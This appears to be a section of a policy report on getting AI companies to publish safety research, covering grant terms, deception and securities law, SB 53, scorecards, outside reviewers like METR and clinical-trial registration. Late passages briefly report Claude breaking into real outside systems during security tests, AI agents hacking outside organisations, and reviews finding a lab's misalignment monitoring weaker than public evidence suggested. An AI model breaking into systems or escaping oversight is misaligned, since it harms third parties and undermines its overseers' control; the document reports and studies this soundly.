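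In 2013 the NIH began delaying the next instalment of a grant if papers from that grant were missing from the public archive. Larivière and Sugimoto, in a 2018 commentary in *Nature*, found that around 90% of papers funded by the NIH were free to read, compared with about a quarter of those funded by Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities. Medical researchers and social scientists have different publishing habits, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole gap. It is still encouraging that a funder can get such high compliance by delaying payments, which is much easier than going to court.

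Repayment terms are also common. When a private foundation in the US makes a grant to a business, tax rules require the business to promise in writing to return any money it doesn't spend on the grant's purpose, and to report each year on what it has done.

The donor in the UCLA case had gone further by naming who would get the money if UCLA didn't meet the conditions. The gift, which paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and was meant to support basic research, would pass to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco, and then to others in the state. A rival school would therefore have had a financial reason to check on UCLA.

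### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years as general support. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

A gift for general support usually creates no trust for a specific purpose. Open Philanthropy kept a copy of OpenAI's early mission page, but its public account of the grant includes no condition that OpenAI keep the promises on that page.

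The board seat gave Karnofsky a view of the whole organisation and a vote on its direction, which a publication clause would not have done. He might have learned about withheld work that nobody had thought to name in a contract. But that influence ended when he left the board in 2021, whereas a written duty to publish could have remained in force. Two years after he left, OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4.

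### Terms for a grant to an AI lab

Suppose a foundation pays an AI company $12 million for three studies of how safeguards fail. The sums and the wording in this table are illustrative.

| Term | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named output | A full report on each study listed in the agreement, whatever the results, with enough detail for others to check it | The company can't publish only the flattering studies |
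| Deadline | 90 days after the experiments end, and no later than a fixed date | The company can't delay by never declaring a study finished |
| Limited review | 30 days to propose cuts that would prevent serious harm, with an outside expert to rule on them | Security review can't become an indefinite commercial veto |
| Staged payment | $1 million when each study starts and $3 million when the report appears | The foundation still holds most of the money when the company decides whether to publish |
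| Repayment | The company returns the first $1 million if it misses the deadline by 60 days | Withholding costs the company everything it was paid for the study |
| Third-party enforcement | A named university can enforce the agreement and receives any money the company forfeits | Somebody else has a reason to act if the foundation loses interest |

The company would have $4 million at stake in each decision to publish. In the earlier model, it gains $2 million from releasing a paper, and the foundation is certain to notice if the paper doesn't appear. Leaving aside any damage to its reputation, the company would therefore publish a paper that costs it up to $6 million, but withhold one that costs it $8 million. To get the $8 million paper released, the foundation would need to raise the amount at stake for that study to $6 million.

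The foundation might get the company's signature for less than this suggests, because when they sign, neither side knows what a study will find. If the company would lose 1 by publishing each of nine studies and 8 by publishing a tenth, its average loss is only 1.7, which is less than the benefit of 2, so it can sensibly promise to publish all ten. It will want to break the promise only when the damaging result arrives, after it has signed the contract.

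Even then, the company could give the money back and keep the results secret. The foundation can write into the contract that repayment isn't a sufficient remedy and that it may ask a judge to order publication, though the judge might refuse. It would be more reliable to have the company deposit its data and drafts with the university as the work proceeds. The university could then publish the results itself if the deadline passed and the outside expert had not approved a delay. The company would have to trust the university's security, and it would probably refuse to deposit anything about its most valuable models.

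Donors should also consider who will enforce a term in ten years. Musk became a competitor of the organisation he had funded, which allowed OpenAI to describe his suit as sabotage. Another donor might invest in the lab and stop pressing it to comply. A university with no stake in any AI company would be a more credible enforcer, provided the donor also set aside money for the university's legal costs.

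Even with these conditions, outsiders wouldn't learn about studies the foundation didn't pay for. A company could use the grant for research unlikely to embarrass it and pay for the rest itself. The foundation could make the grant conditional on the company publishing all its safety research during the grant period, but a large AI company is unlikely to agree to that for $12 million.

### What share of a lab's money could carry conditions

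Philanthropy funds a very small part of what frontier labs now spend. Musk's $38 million is less than 0.3% of the roughly $13.75 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI between 2019 and late 2024. OpenAI's revenue is now about $50 billion a year, so a foundation that gave it $100 million annually, a huge programme by AI safety standards, would add only 0.2%. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised more than 800 times that $100 million.

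That $100 million might look much larger as a share of what a lab spends on safety research, though labs don't generally publish that spending. At $4 million each, the foundation could pay for 25 studies a year, which would be a worthwhile number. But a company with $50 billion in revenue doesn't need the money, so it could decline any study whose findings looked likely to be expensive for it. Grants would then mostly pay for papers the company was willing to publish anyway.

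Donors had much more power over OpenAI in its first two years, when it depended on gifts and Musk was one of the largest givers. Altman and Brockman both replied quickly when he threatened to stop funding it in 2017. By then the founders had realised that building advanced AI might take more capital than they could raise from donations, so donors were about to lose that power. Funders of new labs should ask for publication terms at the outset and make sure the terms survive later funding rounds. The same goes for funders of small nonprofits that study AI safety, where a $12 million grant might cover a large part of the budget.

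A lab may need computing power as well as money. In 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing power in return for being named as a sponsor. A government or cloud company that offered scarce computing capacity could instead ask the lab to publish a study.

### Why an investor might agree

Investors supply far more money than donors, but they normally want the company to protect whatever makes it valuable. They still have some reasons to accept, or even request, a narrow duty to publish safety research.

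Some investors own shares in several labs. In the earlier example, a lab that publishes loses 3 and its rival gains 5. Someone who owns 1% of each gains overall, because the two companies together gain 2. Such an investor might want all of these labs to share safety methods, while an investor with shares only in the publishing lab would object. Publishing may also reduce legal risk, since a company that has disclosed a danger is less exposed to claims that it hid it.

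A publication requirement limited to safety research, with a few months' delay for work that also improves products, might cost investors little compared with what they hope to earn. Investors accepted more unusual conditions in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, limited their returns and told them that its mission came first. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

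The profit cap is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a limit of 100 times the original investment costs an investor nothing unless the company does extremely well, whereas a duty to publish could start to cost money within months. The cap also didn't last, and an investor who can enforce a publication term can agree to drop it when the next funding round makes secrecy more valuable. Investors' terms therefore need an outside enforcer even more than donors' terms do. When investors are competing to join a round, a lab can also choose those who attach no conditions.

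Labs are now turning to the stock market, where buyers take shares on the terms offered, so someone who buys a few Anthropic shares on Nasdaq cannot negotiate a clause on publishing research. A large investor in a private round at OpenAI could still ask for one before the company lists and insist that it stay in force afterwards.

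## Laws against deceptive statements

Small shareholders and customers who subscribe to a chatbot on standard terms can't negotiate a duty to publish, but the law penalises companies that mislead them. Companies remain largely free to keep research private. But if a company claims to be open and isn't, customers or investors may have relied on that claim, and a voluntary promise can become enforceable.

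### The test for deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a company's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, but the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. It judges whether something is misleading from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably or, if the company was addressing a particular group, a reasonable member of that group. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about a product or service.

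Suppose an AI company sells a chatbot to hospitals and writes on its sales page, "We publish every safety study within 90 days of completing it, so you can check our models for yourself." In the past year it completed 40 studies and withheld 15. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital's buyer could reasonably take it literally. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of information about safety. The FTC would have a strong case if it found out about the 15 withheld studies.

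The case is much weaker if the company writes "We believe in open science" instead. The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration or boasting that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A slogan can still be deceptive if it appears alongside specific false claims. The FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of its advertising made buyers more likely to believe the antenna was superior.

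A promise about the future is harder to judge because "we will publish" isn't false on the day the company writes it. But the FTC lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, and a company that leaves a promise on its sales page after deciding to ignore it is misleading each new customer. If the company removes the promise before it starts withholding papers, later customers aren't misled. A forecast, such as the OpenAI Charter's statement about sharing safety research, gives the FTC even weaker grounds to act.

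The biggest obstacle is probably showing that these promises affect purchases. Companies make most of their publication commitments in charters, blog posts and agreements with governments, which researchers and officials read more closely than customers do. A scientist who takes a job because of such a promise isn't making a purchase. The FTC could use a survey to show that customers care about publishing, but few people are likely to choose a chatbot on that basis. In a later policy statement, the FTC (2016) also limited itself to commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a sale, and a company could argue that a statement of principles doesn't qualify.

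Withholding a study is not deceptive in itself, even if customers would benefit from reading it, but it can become deceptive if the company also makes a claim that the study contradicts. A company that advertises a safeguard as reliable while holding a study that shows it failing would be in serious legal trouble, whether or not it had ever promised to publish. So the strongest deception case over a withheld paper may concern what the company said about its product.

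### Privacy promises as a precedent

The FTC has most often enforced voluntary promises in privacy cases. In the 1990s no general US law required online shops to have a privacy policy, but many published one to reassure customers. Toysmart.com, a toy shop majority-owned by Disney, promised never to share customers' personal information with third parties. When the business failed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale.

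The FTC sued that July, alleging that Toysmart had deceived its customers. Under a proposed settlement, Toysmart could sell the list only together with the rest of the website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the old policy. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary instead paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy the list. Toysmart's promise was voluntary and concerned its future conduct, but the company still could not simply abandon it when money was at stake.

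A promise to publish research is harder to enforce than Toysmart's promise to its customers. Those customers had handed over their own data, so the promise plainly mattered to them, and an advertisement revealed the breach. The FTC could also uphold that promise by stopping a sale. To uphold a promise to publish, it would have to make a company release research, but the usual order in a deception case requires the company to stop making the false claim. A company could often comply with that order by deleting the promise.

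The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can instead obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates it. Google accepted such an order in 2011 over its use of Gmail users' data to launch a social network, and agreed to independent privacy audits every two years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million for violating the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. A similar order against an AI company could require regular audits of its claims about publishing, and those audits might do more for openness than a fine.

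### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

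The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking any promise. A subpoena is a way of gathering evidence, and according to 杨, in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, an FTC official said around the end of September that the agency was not asking the companies to change anything. Still, the FTC requested both marketing materials and internal records, as one would expect if it were considering a deception case, because it would need both the companies' claims and the evidence against them. The internal records could include safety studies that the companies never published. The FTC normally keeps such documents confidential, so the public might not learn about them unless a case went to court.

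On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users. These claims concern a product that people use every day, so they fit consumer law much better than a promise to publish research does.

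### When investors can sue

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, if a company misstates a material fact or tells a misleading half-truth. They must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because of it. The rule also covers unlisted shares, so it applies to OpenAI. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them if the registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors, contains a material falsehood.

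A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a good guide to which statements count as deceptive. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to the investors who sued, staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators, and executives decided not to disclose it. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that the risks to its business had not materially changed. Its share price fell when the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October.

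In 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court allowed the claims about the quarterly reports to proceed, because a company can mislead investors by warning that something might go wrong when it already has. But the court upheld the dismissal of claims about broader statements, including ones on Google's commitment to users' privacy, because those statements were too vague. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

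In its registration statement, Anthropic described its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. A judge would probably treat that as puffery. If Anthropic had instead written that it had published every promised risk report on time, but had missed two, investors could point to a false statement of fact. They would still have to show that the missing reports mattered to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

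Warnings about risk can create liability as well as prevent it. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a broad warning might not protect a company that already had a study showing that a particular safeguard was failing in use. The reasoning in the Alphabet case suggests that investors could claim the company had presented an existing problem as only a possibility.

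In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Another law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but not statements made in an initial public offering.

Securities law is also poorly suited to making companies publish the papers they most want to keep from rivals. If a lab withholds a valuable safety method, its shareholders may benefit from the secrecy and so have no loss to sue over. They are more likely to have a claim if the lab hides a failure that later lowers its share price.

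### California's SB 53 and similar rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to what AI companies say about safety. It requires developers that train very powerful models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company decides most of what goes in the framework, but must follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

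The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company is following its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

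SB 53 covers frameworks, risk reports and statements about them. A company can comply with it without publishing any research papers. If a withheld study showed that a company's public statement about catastrophic risk was false, California could penalise the company for the statement but not for withholding the study. A company could perhaps make a publication commitment enforceable by including it in its framework. California could then penalise the company for withholding a study on catastrophic risk, though the company could remove the commitment by amending the framework and explaining why.

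Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from the document that the law makes binding. Anthropic, for example, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the rules on publishing and redacting its regular risk reports. If only that policy requires a particular report, Anthropic could probably miss the deadline without violating SB 53. Falsely claiming that a report contained everything it knew about a catastrophic risk would be a bigger legal problem.

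California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary for that model and that the wording was ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules can leave them ambiguous enough to allow this defence.

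New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but is not due to take effect until January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine them for breaches and for giving it misleading information in response to its requests. The Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

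An older EU consumer law comes closer to covering voluntary promises. A company can violate this law by telling consumers it is bound by a code of conduct and then failing to follow it, if the commitment was firm and verifiable. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a set date might qualify. But the breach must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision, so the EU rule presents the same difficulty as the FTC's test.

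### The November 2026 suit in California

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful: developing AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The list does not include breaking promises or withholding research.

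Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes nearly the reverse of a deception claim. It treats the companies' own warnings about AI as true ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and argues that the companies should therefore stop. It quotes their leaders on the dangers, as well as Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company warned that a catastrophe could be too large for insurers to cover. No judge had ruled on the suit by the day after it was filed, and it would not create a duty to publish if it succeeded.

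The same California law does cover misleading statements, and, unusually, it once let people sue over them even if they had lost nothing themselves. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike in 1998 over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that Nike's statements were commercial speech, even though they concerned how Nike made its shoes rather than the shoes themselves. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million.

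That ruling could help someone argue that an AI company's claims about its research practices are commercial speech. But in 2004 Californians voted to limit private suits under the law to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A researcher who couldn't read a paper because a company didn't publish it would struggle to meet that condition, which doesn't apply to suits by the attorney general.

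| Law | Statements it covers | Who can enforce it | Main consequence | When it could apply to a withheld paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Claims likely to affect purchases | The FTC | An order, with fines for violating it | The company misled customers about publishing, or about a product the paper concerns |
| Rule 10b-5 | Statements that matter to investors | Investors and the federal securities regulator | Damages or penalties | The paper shows that a statement to investors was misleading |
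| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and claims about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The paper contradicts such a claim, or the framework requires its release |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading statements, among other unfair practices | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | An order to stop or repay money | The company misled people about it in promoting its business |

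### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company can avoid liability for breaking a promise by not making one. Google avoided the word "commit" in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and its earlier privacy cases may help explain why. Having been penalized for breaking its word, Google had an obvious reason to choose its words carefully, though nobody has shown that the privacy cases caused this caution.

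Anthropic's recent conduct is less clear evidence. It weakened its promise to pause development in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. But according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave a different reason for the change, that some of its old commitments made sense only under certain conditions. Anthropic also added promises about risk reports at the same time, which a company mainly worried about liability would probably have avoided. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's registration statement, where false statements carry more legal risk, played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That could be legal caution or an attempt to appeal to investors.

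Legal liability might backfire by discouraging companies from promising to publish. In the earlier model, a company has ten papers that each bring a benefit of 2 and cost from 1 to 10 to publish. It publishes two without a promise, and five if it makes a promise and expects a penalty of 3 for each paper withheld. That promise costs it 21 overall, counting the penalties and the losses from publishing papers it would otherwise have kept private. If liability raises the expected penalty to 6, the company publishes eight papers, but the promise costs it 33.

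A company that expects to gain 25 in recruitment and trust from the promise would make it under weaker enforcement but not under stronger enforcement, so stronger enforcement would reduce the number of papers it publishes from five to two. A company that expects to gain 40 would make the promise either way, and stronger enforcement would raise its number from five to eight. Outsiders could also trust the remaining promises more, because a secretive company would lose more than it gained by making one.

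Losing some promises would do little harm. If a company stops calling itself open for fear of the FTC, customers lose a claim they shouldn't have relied on. Losing a demanding target that the company would have met most of the time is worse. The good-faith defence in SB 53 should reduce that risk. The requirement to publish a framework also reduces it, because a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing, although it can still write a weak framework.

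These laws may discourage companies from speaking frankly about danger more than they discourage promises. The nonprofits based their November suit partly on executives' public warnings, and company lawyers can now cite it when they advise against frank statements. Curi reports that Anthropic has also told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. If officials choose whom to investigate for political reasons, the companies that have written most about safety will have given them the most material.

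Regulators could limit these effects by focusing on false statements about what a company has already done. A company that reports completing 200 safety studies and publishing 140 takes little legal risk if the figures are right. It doesn't have to predict what it will be willing to publish in five years, and an investigator can check its figures against its internal records. But none of these laws requires a company to report these figures.

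## Outside tracking, with lessons from clinical trials

Outsiders can compare an AI company's promises with what it has made public, though they can't compel it to reveal how many safety studies it has completed. Several groups now score AI companies this way. Their scores work fairly well for reports that a company owes with each new model, but badly for research, because scorers can't see what a company has withheld. Medical researchers had the same problem and partly solved it by announcing each clinical trial before anyone knew the result.

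### What the White House scorecard measured

The most detailed check on a set of AI promises is still the scorecard of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues, in which 16 companies met an average of 53% of the 30 indicators. The researchers used documents the companies published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

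Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, the only commitment that itself required them to publish anything. Anthropic met all seven indicators, OpenAI five and Apple one. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five reported safety evaluations. Amazon described how it had tested its models by attacking them but left out the results, so it got no point for adversarial testing.

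Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for advancing AI safety research. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI did not. The point was easy to get. Anthropic got it for describing its research directions, and Amazon for developing and sharing safety tools. Wang and colleagues could credit only what companies disclosed, so a company that published one study and withheld 20 could get the same point as a company that published all 21.

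The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Some points required no action. Anthropic, for example, got full marks for watermarking sound and images because its models didn't produce either.

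A better test would score both signatories and companies that never signed, before and after July 2023. If signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 60% while other companies' rose from 30% to 45%, the commitments could plausibly explain about five points of the signatories' 20-point rise.

### What other scorecards count

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies from A to F. The experts use public documents and companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, which had 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five companies got D or D−. One indicator covers the technical safety research a company has published. Expert graders can judge the quality of that research, which a yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure, but companies can more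 easily dismiss a grade as opinion.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score what companies disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures openness about a product, so a company could score very well while its safety team published nothing.

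AI Lab Watch came closer to measuring publication. Its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they did to prevent extreme risks, including whether they published safety research and helped outside researchers. He gave more weight to the actions he considered most important. Even the leading company scored well under half of the possible points. The project was largely his work, and it appears not to have been regularly updated since 2025.

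Trackers of the Seoul commitments mostly check whether companies have published a safety framework and what is in it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, graded the signatories. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, compares the frameworks. Its December 2025 update covered 12 of the 20 signatories, a fairly good result for a promise with a deadline.

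| Tracker | Method | Results | Does it measure published research? | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators, from companies' public documents | Average 53% at the end of 2024 | One indicator, which a description of research can satisfy | One-off study |
| AI Safety Index | Expert grades, from documents and a survey | C+ to D− in December 2025 | One indicator on technical safety research | Regular editions |
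| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 yes-or-no indicators on main models | Average about 40 in December 2025 | No | Regular editions |
| AI Lab Watch | One researcher's weighted scores | Every company well under half | Yes, as part of a wider score | Apparently none since 2025 |
| METR's comparison of frameworks | Reading of published policies | 12 companies in December 2025 | No | Updated periodically |

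Scorers can reach different verdicts on the same promise. Companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders for finding weaknesses in their AI systems. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published in Transformer a year after the first companies signed, Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment a few months later. OpenAI may have improved its programme in between, or the scorers may have applied different standards. Stein-Perlman also thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, because the wording was loose enough for a weak programme to qualify.

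None of these trackers calculates what share of its safety research a company publishes. Those that cover research assess only published work, which favours large companies. A lab that published 60 of its 150 studies would look more productive than a lab that published 40 of its 50, even though the first withheld 90 studies and the second withheld 10.

### Whether scoring changes what companies disclose

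The best evidence that scoring can work comes from the Transparency Index. Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in its first edition, in October 2023. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed information that had not been public, covering an average of about 17 indicators each. Many were evidently willing to release information once someone asked for it in a form that affected a score.

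The average score fell back to about 40 in the 2025 edition, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, which partly explains the fall in the average. But a company that cared a great deal about its ranking would have kept up with the changes.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 tested whether public criticism could do more. Google had promised at Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but it released a preview without a model card and published a six-page card three weeks later. Nolan reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

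Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Its defence depends on whether a preview counts as a release. In May it had said that a fuller report would come with the final version, and a longer one did appear in late June. The distinction between a preview and a release wouldn't have mattered much to somebody using the model in April, since the label didn't change the model's risks.

The letter did prompt one disclosure. The lawmakers had complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing, and Google replied that the institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google also published a model card when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The criticism may have contributed to this, but by then California had passed SB 53 and European rules on powerful models had begun to apply, so Google also had legal reasons to publish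 the card on time.

Companies can also respond to scrutiny by narrowing the promise. In 2025 OpenAI said it wouldn't publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan. The White House text roughly allowed this, since it covered only models more powerful than a company's current best. A tracker could still point out that people were using a new model with no report, but couldn't say that OpenAI had clearly broken its commitment.

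In all these cases, outsiders could see that something was missing. The lawmakers knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro existed and could look for its model card. They could not have written a similar letter about a study that Google had never mentioned.

### Reviewers who have seen unpublished material

Some outside reviewers can now read material that companies leave out of their public reports. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, read the internal version of the report. They assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently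 ruling out misalignment". After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A scorer working from public documents would probably have given Anthropic full credit for this report, and could not have known that the missing examples supported the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic cut nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during its checks. The right still matters because a reviewer who expects a veto may write more cautiously, and because a reader who finds no review can't tell whether METR didn't write one or Anthropic blocked it.

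METR got better terms soon afterwards. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also provided equipment and a workspace, and gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, but kept the right to redact confidential information.

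Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the redactions undisclosed, because readers know that the missing evidence exists and roughly what it concerns.

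METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Some evidence suggests that giving outside reviewers access changes what a company finds and reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, preparing to share transcripts with METR, an outside reviewer, led Anthropic's staff to a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

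Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and later updated its review. It said it expected the company to revise the public version of the report much as the update anticipated. An annual scorecard is unlikely to improve a document in this way.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also tried this, joining Anthropic in a pilot exercise covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions. Other reviewers could include the same statement in their reports with very little effort.

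All of this work concerns risk, and nobody has asked METR to count shelved papers. Staff with this much access could easily do so if the agreement allowed it, but a company that disliked the count could decline to renew the arrangement.

### What employees may legally disclose

Employees already know about some withheld studies, but an employee who passes one to an outside tracker risks dismissal and a lawsuit, because unpublished research is normally confidential under employment contracts and may be a trade secret.

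American law makes exceptions mainly for reports to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a breach of that law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

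These exceptions do little to protect an employee who reports a broken promise to publish. Withholding a study is usually legal, so reporting only that isn't reporting a violation. The employee has more protection if the study contradicts what the company told investors, or what it said publicly about catastrophic risk. Even then, the protection covers reporting to officials, who may keep the report confidential, but not giving the paper to a journalist.

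Companies could fix part of this themselves by amending their contracts to let staff disclose how many of their safety papers had been blocked by managers, and the general reasons. A tracker could then collect this information anonymously. Employees wouldn't reveal any findings, and a company that said it rarely blocked papers would have little reason to object.

### How clinical trials got a denominator

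Drug companies and universities also used to decide for themselves which results to release. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) could measure how this skewed the published record because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own list of the trials. The FDA had 74 studies of 12 antidepressants on file and considered 38 of them positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 studies, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive.

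A doctor who read every published paper would therefore have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The real figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. Even a careful reader couldn't have discovered this from the journals, because 23 of the studies weren't in them. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's list to find the total number of studies.

Researchers enter a clinical trial in a public register at or near its start. They state the treatment they will test, the number of participants, the outcome that will count as success and the expected finish date. Nobody knows at that stage whether the result will be welcome, so the sponsor can't leave only the failures off the register. Once the trial has finished and the deadline for results has passed, anyone can see if the results are missing.

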